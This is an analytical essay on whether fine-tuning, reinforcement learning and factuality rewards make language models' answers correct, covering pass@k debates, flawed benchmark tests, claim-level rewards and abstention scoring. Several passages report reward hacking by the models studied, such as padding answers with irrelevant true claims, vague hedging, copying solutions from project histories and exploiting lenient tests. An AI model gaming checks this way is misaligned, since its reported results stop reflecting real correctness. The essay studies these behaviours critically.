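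Smaller experiments isolate the effect of training much better. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a single base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on about 7,500 mathematical problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 64.5 to 77.5 percent on MATH-500 and from 28.5 to 39.6 percent on the harder OlympiadBench. The test questions were not in the training set, so fine-tuning made the model's answers correct more often on new problems. This is direct evidence against the objection's conclusion, at least for mathematics.

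### New ability or more frequent success

Whether the model has learned anything new is much harder to say. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the training only makes solutions the base model could already produce more frequent. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, its chance of counting as solved is

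$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

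For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and 0.1 percent. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has only a 23 percent chance of solving the second.

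For somebody who asks a question once and can't check the answer, this is still a large gain in correctness, because one right solution among 256 is of little use if they can't tell which it is. But a programmer with good tests can run many attempts and keep whichever passes, and may do better with the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that losing rare successes makes a model less useful for search, even if its accuracy on one attempt improves.

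Wen, Liu and colleagues replied that pass@k counts the base model's lucky answers as successes. They counted a correct answer only if the reasoning was also sound, which they checked by having an 8-billion-parameter model judge it several times. By this measure, the trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier tests, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

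This probably explains part of the pattern, but not all. Yue and colleagues had read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing. The reply is based on one pair of models and on an automated judge that sometimes contradicted itself.

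Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation. With eight solutions per problem, even one success suggests a success rate of around one in eight, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts is practically certain to succeed. Further training on such a problem therefore cannot improve pass@256. It can only concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which makes rarer ones that other problems may need less likely. In their runs, continuing from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average accuracy on two harder tests from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

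Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although more problems stopped being solvable. Chance could account for some of the gains, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Chance is a less likely explanation for their other result, that training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. The model would have learned nothing from these problems under GRPO, but they scored each failure as −1 without comparing it to the group, so the model learned to avoid its wrong solutions.

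Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives most weight to the problems the model has not yet solved. These are the percentages of problems solved, with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, for comparison:

| Test | Base, 1 attempt | BBG, 1 attempt | Base, 256 attempts | REINFORCE, 256 attempts | BBG, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
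| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

So the model can avoid losing rare solutions and still keep most of the gain in accuracy. The evidence that BBG adds new ability is weaker, because on three of the tests it roughly equals the base model at 256 attempts, and the ten-point gain on the AIME is three problems out of 30.

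Later work on programming found a similar pattern. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO had the best accuracy on one attempt but did worse than its base model at 512 attempts. A version trained only on failures stayed ahead of the base model, by a margin that grew with the number of attempts. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also cites a study, ProRL, in which prolonged training kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult tasks but reached a plateau on others.

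The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it did not produce before. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 40 percent of the time, independently of the others. The base model can then produce the whole solution, but only about once in 9,500 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost always fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 80 percent, the model succeeds about once in nine attempts.

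The limit Yue and colleagues found also applies only to reinforcement learning, not to all fine-tuning. A model of the same size that had learned to imitate the solutions of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Whichever side is right, reinforcement learning does improve accuracy on a single attempt, which matters most for whether fine-tuning can make a model's answers correct.

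### When the check is wrong

A model trained to pass a check learns whatever passes, which may differ from what is correct. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which models repair faults in real software, shows how large the difference can be. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a repair counts as correct if it makes failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16 percent of the benchmark.

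OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, but later withdrew the recommendation after finding that roughly 30 percent of the tasks were broken, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An independent audit of 100 problems, in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, most often found the opposite flaw: tests so lenient that they barely checked the required function. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of solving the tasks.

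These are benchmarks, but tests with the same flaws would do more damage as a reward. Suppose a model writes eight repairs, of which three are correct, and the tests require a particular class name that only one of the three uses. That repair gets an advantage of +2.65. The other two correct repairs get −0.38, the same as the five wrong ones, so the model learns more about the name than about the repair. With lenient tests, a repair that does almost nothing can get the full reward. Something similar happened when Wen, Zhong and colleagues used two simple tests as a reward.

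Checks in mathematics have a milder version of the same problem. Programs often look for the final answer in a box, so a model can raise its score by learning to put the answer there. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores rose on every test. They think some of the early gains from this kind of training come from better presentation of answers rather than better reasoning. The gains in their table were measured with the more lenient rule, so they are less likely to come from better presentation.

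### Whether the gains reach facts

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 and o4-mini models for the early finding that reasoning models tended to hallucinate more than models without reasoning training. Comparisons between released models don't isolate the cause, so Shi, Zhao and Song ran their own experiment.

Researchers trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, all of them answerable. A right answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned nothing. Kalai and colleagues showed that this kind of grading rewards guessing. The researchers then gave the models problems that lacked necessary information and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Refusals fell for all four models. One model refused 30 percent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and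 8 percent afterwards. On factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, the trained models refused between 1 and 16 percent of the time.

The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only refusals on those. The model that had refused 8 percent of the word problems now refused 85 percent. It also refused 99 percent of the unanswerable factual questions, although its training had contained only mathematics. It solved 85 percent of grade-school problems, compared with 90 percent after ordinary training. The smallest model's refusal rate hardly changed until the share of unanswerable problems in training reached 30 percent.

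So the damage came largely from the choice of problems and rewards, and a developer can reverse much of it. But the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't measure how often the model would also refuse questions it could answer. The test also provides little evidence about questions like Kalai's birthday, which has an answer that the model may not have. Nothing in the wording of a birthday question would help the model work that out, whereas the wording of a question about all aliens shows that it can't be answered.

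Later systems suggest that a model trained to reason can still abstain. OpenAI's entry for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad gave no answer to the sixth problem. In an interview with two of the researchers, Scientific American presented this as a major step towards addressing hallucination. Both o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini reason before they answer, but on SimpleQA gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often and so gave fewer wrong answers, though it did not give more correct ones.

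According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the reasoning that models learn from checked answers helps much less with general questions than with problems a program can check. Such reasoning can help when a model has the relevant facts but fails to combine them, as in some of the errors about scientists that Hu and colleagues studied, but it can't produce a date that the model never learned. If the model guesses Kalai's birthday evenly among 365 dates, the chance that any of eight attempts is right is about 2 percent. Even if one is right, reinforcing it teaches the model only that date. The checker must also already have the right date, or look it up, for example by retrieving documents, before it can give the reward.

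## Rewarding checked facts

A program can check a calculation by comparing its answer with a known result, but it can't check a biography that way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one biography written by a model. Fine-tuning needs thousands of such judgements, so Tian and colleagues had software make them. If this works, premise 4 (that the signals used in fine-tuning do not measure truth) is false for ordinary facts as well as for mathematics.

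### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Their system collects several answers to the same prompt, such as a request for a biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, and GPT-3.5 splits each answer into individual claims. In one version, a small model checks each claim against Wikipedia, and the answer's score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

The other version uses no outside text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as when Yo-Yo Ma was born, and a language model answers it 20 times. If the different answers make up shares $p_1,\dots,p_k$ of the total, the claim's score is

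$$\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

If 70 percent of the model's sampled answers are 1955 and 30 percent are 1953, the score is $0.49+0.09=0.58$. For a calibrated model, this is the chance that a single sampled answer is right.

In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average score counts as preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the language model on these pairs. It has the same goal as human feedback training but doesn't use a separate reward model.

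Tian and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on text about some people and medical conditions and tested them on others. For a supervised version of Llama 2, training on the Wikipedia scores raised the number of right facts per biography from 13.5 to 19.3 and cut wrong ones from 6.5 to 2.8. The paper's headline result, a 53 percent lower error rate on biographies, compares this model with Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which had different fine-tuning. The paper also reports that 77.4 percent of the chat model's facts and 88.0 percent of the newly trained model's were right, which implies an error rate about 47 percent lower. When the researchers started from the chat model, wrong facts fell by only about 30 percent.

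The version without outside text is relevant to premise 3, that no internal state separates facts from plausible falsehoods. Its training relied only on a language model's confidence, yet it cut wrong facts per biography from 6.5 to 3.7. Right facts also fell slightly, from 13.5 to 12.7. Confidence is evidently some guide to whether a claim is true, but a popular myth that the model always repeats would get a perfect confidence score.

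### How partial credit goes wrong

DPO learned here from answers collected once, before training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, instead scored new answers throughout training, using GRPO, the algorithm common in mathematics. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to reason before answering. A checker called VeriScore extracted the claims from each answer and looked for support in Google results. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ had support, the reward was

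$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\, b ,$$

where $b$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance.

The third term is there because a model can raise the other two without answering the question. In an early run, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and went on to list correct facts about immigration law. Averages over six tests show how much the choice of terms matters:

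| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The model trained on accuracy and detail had the highest share of supported claims, but the judge rated its answers lowest. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, describes the same problem, which it calls dilution, with a penalty on the share of false claims. If 3 of an answer's 10 claims are false, adding 20 trivial true claims lowers the share from 30 to 10 percent without removing any errors.

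Developers can also limit which details they reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards the model for including verified facts that the base model could already state, so rewarding detail should not encourage the model to make claims beyond what it has learned.

It is not yet clear how easily others can reproduce the gains from rewarding accuracy and relevance. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran this kind of training on a reduced budget. The share of supported claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual prompts, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and the answers became less detailed. However, the average reward rose by only 0.014 over 400 steps, so the model had barely learned the rewarded behavior, and the rerun is better evidence that the method needs a larger budget than that it doesn't work.

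### All or nothing

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) removed partial credit. They applied their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward, to two small reasoning models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

The training prompts are requests from chatbot users that call for facts. Before training, the researchers searched Google for each prompt and stored up to ten relevant pages. During training, the model generates eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, a keyword search selects the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checks the whole answer for contradictions with those passages. The answer gets a reward of 1 if Qwen3-32B finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. GRPO uses these rewards to adjust the model, with the usual KL penalty to keep it close to the original.

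Without partial credit, a model can't raise its reward by padding an answer. Suppose an answer has ten claims, of which seven are right on average, and the model could add another that is 90 percent likely to be right. If the reward is the share of claims that are right, adding it raises the expected score from 0.70 to 0.72. If the reward is all-or-nothing and errors are independent, adding it lowers the chance of a reward by a tenth. Even a trivial claim that is certain to be true, which would raise the share of right claims, has no effect on the all-or-nothing reward.

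But the all-or-nothing reward never encourages the model to include a detail either. An answer with almost no information gets full marks, and so does "I don't know". Only the KL penalty discourages such answers. In one test with a penalty a third as strong, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers.

The check also misses some errors, because Qwen3-32B has instructions to accept information that the passages neither support nor contradict. If no passage gives Kalai's birthday, the model can state any date and still receive the reward. The method therefore penalises only errors about facts that the retrieved pages cover, and relies on the model to generalise from those to obscure facts.

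In long answers, the share of false or unsupported claims from Qwen3-8B fell from 61.9 to 37.5 percent, a reduction of about 39 percent. On short questions, wrong answers fell by 44.4 percentage points on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying popularity, and by 21.7 points on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions. The abstract gives these two figures as percentages, but the reductions relative to the original errors were about 62 and 43 percent.

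The researchers also trained the same model on other rewards. When the reward was VeriScore's share of supported claims, the rate of factual errors in long answers fell to 40.6 percent, almost as far as with the all-or-nothing reward. But the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the quality of answers, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward left it at 53.9. The model trained on VeriScore had learned to add irrelevant truths and to replace details with vague statements that are hard to get wrong. When the reward was a general quality rating from a language model, the error rate in long answers rose to 65.4 percent. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. This is roughly what we would expect from premise 4 for a reward based on general approval.

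Turning VeriScore into an all-or-nothing score with a threshold of 0.5 still hurt quality, so partial credit was not the only cause. It probably also matters that Qwen3-32B checks the answer as a whole. The comparison is somewhat unfair to continuous rewards, because Chen, Asai and colleagues describe no relevance term in their version, and that term largely fixed the problem in Meta's experiments. They also stopped training whenever a model lost more than 10 percent on any of their ten quality benchmarks, so the stable scores partly reflect how they chose the final model.

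### More right answers or fewer attempts

A method can reduce errors by making the model right more often or by making it answer less. For the two sets of short questions, Chen, Asai and colleagues report enough to separate these. The table gives percentages of all questions for Qwen3-8B. The shares of right answers, and of abstentions before training, are arithmetic from the figures they report:

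| Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

The model improved only by answering less often. On PopQA, abstentions rose by 46.8 points, while wrong answers fell by 44.4 points and right answers by 2.4. On GPQA, wrong answers fell by 21.7 points and right answers by 4.6. The training neither added nor erased facts. When the researchers told the model to guess if it didn't know, its accuracy was almost the same as before training, 20.6 percent on PopQA compared with 20.2.

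The model abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong, though. Had it chosen the same number of extra PopQA abstentions at random, it would have lost about 10 points of right answers instead of 2.4, and on GPQA 13 instead of 4.6. The training prompts did not come from either test, so the model must have learned to act on some difference in its own states that carries over to new questions. This is further evidence against premise 3 in the weaker sense, that models can't distinguish what they have learned from what they are guessing.

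Right answers didn't increase, which is perhaps surprising. The ideal solution to this kind of training, as in human feedback training, multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Suppose the model answers a training question correctly 20 percent of the time and wrongly 75 percent, and abstains the other 5 percent. Right answers and abstentions get the same reward, so removing the wrong answers would leave it right 80 percent of the time and abstaining 20 percent. But this depends on Qwen3-32B using its passages to mark the wrong answers. On a new question, the model has to tell right from wrong by itself, and it had apparently learned instead to notice when it was unsure.

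Long answers are harder to analyse because the model chooses what to talk about. These are average numbers of claims per answer before and after training:

| Experiment | Right claims | Wrong or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, biographies, from supervised Llama 2 | 13.5 → 19.3 | 6.5 → 2.8 |
| Tian and colleagues, biographies, from Llama 2 chat | 21.4 → 20.0 | 6.3 → 4.4 |
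| Tian and colleagues, medical answers, from Llama 2 chat | 9.6 → 11.9 | 6.7 → 6.2 |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, six tests | 23.5 → 29.0 | 22.1 → 10.8 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they use different models and checkers. The last row shows the same pattern as the short questions. The model made 16.4 fewer claims per biography, and nearly all of the missing claims had been wrong. In Meta's experiment, total claims fell by about 6 while unsupported claims fell by about 11, so roughly half of the improvement came with fewer claims and the other half with more correct ones.

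A fine-tuned model can make more correct claims in a long answer by choosing easier facts, without recalling any it previously got wrong. In a biography, for example, it can mention someone's profession instead of their wedding date, which is harder to get right. A short question rules this out because it fixes the fact in advance. The counts of correct claims in long answers therefore show that the text became more accurate, but they are weak evidence that the model became better at answering any particular question.

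### Answers within reach

Better evidence comes from a reward that pays only for right answers. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models on short factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning, and the researchers removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in training. These are the percentages that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly:

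| Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 | 62.4 | 69.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 46.4 |
| PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

Two other models of similar size showed the same pattern, and a 72-billion-parameter model improved from 35 to 50 percent on Natural Questions. Averaged over the three smaller models and all four tests, correct answers rose by about 27 percent in relative terms, or about 36 percent without SimpleQA. Training on some facts made the models answer questions about other facts correctly more often, which the objection says fine-tuning cannot do in general. Supervised fine-tuning did nearly as well on PopQA, so reinforcement learning's advantage is less consistent than the averages suggest.

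Training helped most on questions that the model already answered correctly some of the time. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers from each model before training and counted how many were right. Among Natural Questions that a model had at first got wrong, training fixed about 52 percent of those with 9 to 16 right samples, but only 6 to 13 percent of those with none. The gap between the models before and after training also narrowed substantially as the number of attempts per question increased, up to 256. They conclude that training mostly moves probability onto facts that the model already holds. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) supports this conclusion, since training on rare facts helped the model produce common ones that it had previously failed to produce.

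After training, the model correctly answered some questions that it had got wrong in all 128 earlier samples. This does not establish that it learned new facts, because 128 samples are too few to show that a fact was missing, just as 256 failed attempts did not show that a model could not solve a mathematical problem. Some of the new correct answers may also be lucky guesses on questions with few plausible answers.

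The same reasoning explains why models can learn from questions they failed to answer correctly in any of 128 samples. These questions made up about 18 percent of the training data, yet training on them alone produced, on average, 83 percent of the gain from using all the data. Over many rounds of training, the model occasionally produced a right answer to some of them, and the reward made that answer more likely. On SimpleQA, where the models hardly ever answered correctly, there were too few right answers to reinforce, and accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

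The extreme case is a birthday that the model never learned and can only guess at random. If the training set had a thousand such people, one round of eight attempts each would find about 22 birthdays. Reinforcing those 22 dates would not help with anyone else's. Checking the guesses would also require all thousand dates, so supervised examples could have supplied all of them directly.

Rewarding a model for avoiding contradictions teaches it to leave out what it doesn't know, while rewarding it for right answers gets it to state more of what it does know. But the reward for right answers gives no credit for abstaining. *KARL* (2026) found that a right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy but entirely suppressed abstention. Some researchers therefore give abstention its own score, as in the three-level reward of *TruthRL* (2025).

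### Adding facts earlier

If a model can't find a missing fact through rewards alone, the training has to supply it. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) supplies missing facts to base models, before any chat training. Despite its name, this is fine-tuning by the usual definition, because it changes the weights of a model that has finished pretraining.

They think that common facts crowd out rare ones. If a corpus says that brand A's shoes are red a thousand times more often than it says that brand B's are blue, a model may learn to answer "red" for any brand. Their method first collects the wrong answers that the model most often gives to each type of question. DPO then trains the model to prefer the true answer over five of these popular wrong ones, while the ordinary next-token loss raises the probability of the true answer:

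$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{next\ token}} .$$

Accuracy on PopQA rose from 13 to 38 percent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 16 to 49 percent for the 8-billion version, and from 19 to 63 percent for the 14-billion version. All of the gain came from right answers rather than abstentions. But Liu, Lv and colleagues trained on PopQA's questions with their true answers and describe no separate set of test questions, so the models may have memorised the answers. They suggest instead that the method brings out latent knowledge. In their example, "What is Yungay the capital of?", the model initially gave the right answer a probability of about $6\times10^{-33}$. That is hardly evidence that the model already knew the answer, and no feasible amount of sampling would have produced it for a reward to reinforce.

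The ablations suggest that much of the benefit comes from ordinary training on true answers. That alone brought the smallest model to 30 percent accuracy, while DPO alone lowered it to 10 percent. With both, the model reached 38 percent. So suppressing popular wrong answers seems to help only alongside training on the right ones. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the researchers started from the base model (24.6 points) or the version already trained for chat (22.5 points).

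The method looks like a much safer way to store a known list of facts than plain supervised fine-tuning, which reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics from 84 percent to under 1 percent. Liu, Lv and colleagues report no noticeable overall decline with their method, though the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.1 percent. They haven't shown that the method improves answers to questions outside the list.

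### Looking the answer up

A developer can let the model search while it answers, so that it doesn't have to store the fact. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe earlier work, Search-R1, that trained a model to do this on simple questions with short answers. The model writes search queries and reads the results before answering, and is rewarded if its final answer is right. It can then use the same search method to look up another person's birthday, whereas reinforcing a lucky guess about one birthday doesn't help it with the next.

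Search also changes what premise 2 requires. To use a birthday it has just read, a model only needs to recognise that the text answers the question. It doesn't need an internal state that separates true dates from false ones. If it searches before every factual answer, it doesn't need to detect that it lacks the date either. The answer's correctness then comes from the page it relies on, so it can be no more reliable than that page.

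Models do very well on simple questions when they can search the web. *HalluHard* (2026) cites 90 percent accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1 percent for GPT-5-thinking with web search. For comparison, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right in OpenAI's figures. About 3 percent of SimpleQA's own answers are probably faulty, so the test can hardly measure further improvement, including that of newer models. *HalluHard* argues for harder tests and points to studies in which models hallucinated more about subjects without a Wikipedia page, where search has less to find.

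Training with a reward doesn't guarantee that a model will use its search tool. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes customer-support agents rewarded for the accuracy and coverage of their answers. In early runs, the agents nearly stopped consulting the company's knowledge base. The researchers then added a bonus of $0.2pq$, where $p$ is the share of the answer's claims that are supported and $q$ is the share of the relevant sections that the agent retrieved, and capped the total reward at 1. Retrieval increased and hallucinations fell modestly. Doubling the bonus to $0.4pq$, however, raised the hallucination rate to 30.7 percent.

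The cap may explain why. If accuracy and coverage both equal $p$ and the agent retrieves everything relevant, the total is $1.2p$ with the smaller bonus and $1.4p$ with the larger one. The agent then reaches the maximum reward at 83 percent accuracy with the smaller bonus and 71 percent with the larger one, and higher accuracy adds no reward. The paper suggests that a weaker incentive may be part of the cause.

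Another problem is that the search may find nothing useful. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't encourage the model to report this. The model may then guess, just as it would from memory.

Models can also misuse sources. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) added citations to claims and tested seven models, including GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, a citation increased hallucination whether it was real or fabricated. The effect was clearest for true claims, where a fabricated citation raised Claude's hallucination rate by 15 points and GPT's by 20. For false claims, it lowered the rate in some models, including Claude, perhaps because the citation made them examine the claim more closely. The experiment didn't involve search, but it suggests that training a model to follow its sources could make it react too strongly to the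 mere presence of a source.

Models with search sometimes invent sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) studies cited web addresses that don't exist, which models can produce even when the claim is true. A program can easily check whether an address exists, so a developer could add this check to the reward. Checking whether the page supports the claim is harder and requires the same kind of imperfect checker that the other factual rewards depend on.

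## Training a model to say "I don't know"

When a model has not stored a fact and cannot look it up, rewarding right answers does little to help. The model can still avoid a false statement by abstaining. Avoiding false statements is a weaker goal than correctness, and it should be easier to train. Fine-tuning needs a difference the model can detect (premise 2), and here the model only has to detect that it is unsure.

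### How grading rewards guesses

When a grader gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a very unlikely guess scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess always has this advantage, whatever the model believes about the possible answers, as long as one of those answers must earn the point. At least one answer then has a chance above zero of earning it, while "I don't know" has no chance.

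Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. An answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model may still score higher by inventing an answer than by abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models, even if they don't use them as training rewards. A method that removes false statements usually removes some right answers too, so it looks worse on these benchmarks. This could plausibly explain why hallucinations persist, though the survey does not measure how much developers' decisions depend on these ten benchmarks.

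Kalai and colleagues also tested o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. As in the figures from OpenAI's post, the older model, o4-mini, answered slightly more questions correctly (20.6 percent against 16.0) but was wrong far more often (76.8 percent against 20.8). The researchers then added a note that only correct answers earned credit, so the model should guess if unsure. With the note, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini got 20.2 percent.

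With the note, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred instead of abstaining, and got about 6 of them right and 56 wrong. Only about 9 percent of these extra guesses were right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it could not answer.

### A penalty for errors

The usual remedy is to take points away for wrong answers, as some versions of the American SAT once did. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs $L$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p-(1-p)L$, which is above zero exactly when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence $t$, we set $L=t/(1-t)$. The expected score becomes

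$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive when $p$ is above $t$ and negative when it is below.

For a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$ points. (The preprint misprints it as 2.) If a model assigns a 60 percent probability to its answer about a birthday, the expected score for answering is $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ points, so it should abstain. At 80 percent, the expected score is $+0.2$, so it should answer. Penalties of 1 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 50 and 90 percent, and a penalty of zero is the same as scoring by ordinary accuracy.

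A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving $t$ points for abstaining and zero for an error. If $t$ is 0.75, the model that is 60 percent sure would average 0.6 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining.

The right penalty depends on what the answer is for. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. In the published specification for its models, OpenAI says only that a right answer is better than no answer, and that no answer is better than a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A model that can adjust to the stated rule no longer has to trade accuracy against caution, because it can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. The preprint calls this ability behavioural calibration.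 Testers can measure it by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

The researchers acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Somebody who asks for Kalai's birthday does not say how bad a wrong date would be, so even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly would need a sensible default.

### Four models and a consistency check

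To test whether open rubrics would change which methods look good, Kalai and colleagues put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the first answer stands, and otherwise the reply is "I don't know". These are percentages of all questions, with no scoring rule stated. The shares of wrong answers are arithmetic from the published scores:

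| Model | Right, alone | Right, with check | Wrong, alone | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

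With a penalty of 1 point, mentioning the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the check. Adding the check raised these scores further, to 0.30 and 0.26. With open rubrics, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty, including zero.

The accuracy gain at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because it came from a different method than the one that lost accuracy before. Abstaining is pointless at zero penalty, so the researchers changed the check to pick the better of the two answers, which raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points. This is still a fair test of whether a second attempt helps.

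At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A model scores below zero at a penalty of 3 only if fewer than 75 percent of the answers it gives are right, so each model was answering many questions on which it should have abstained. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still not often enough.

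### What confidence has to work with

A threshold is useful only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Calibration alone does not guarantee this. A calibrated model that is 60 percent confident on every question would have to abstain on all of them at a threshold of 75 percent.

Kalai and colleagues cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), as evidence that a model's internal activations and its replies to questions about its own answers help predict whether those answers are right.

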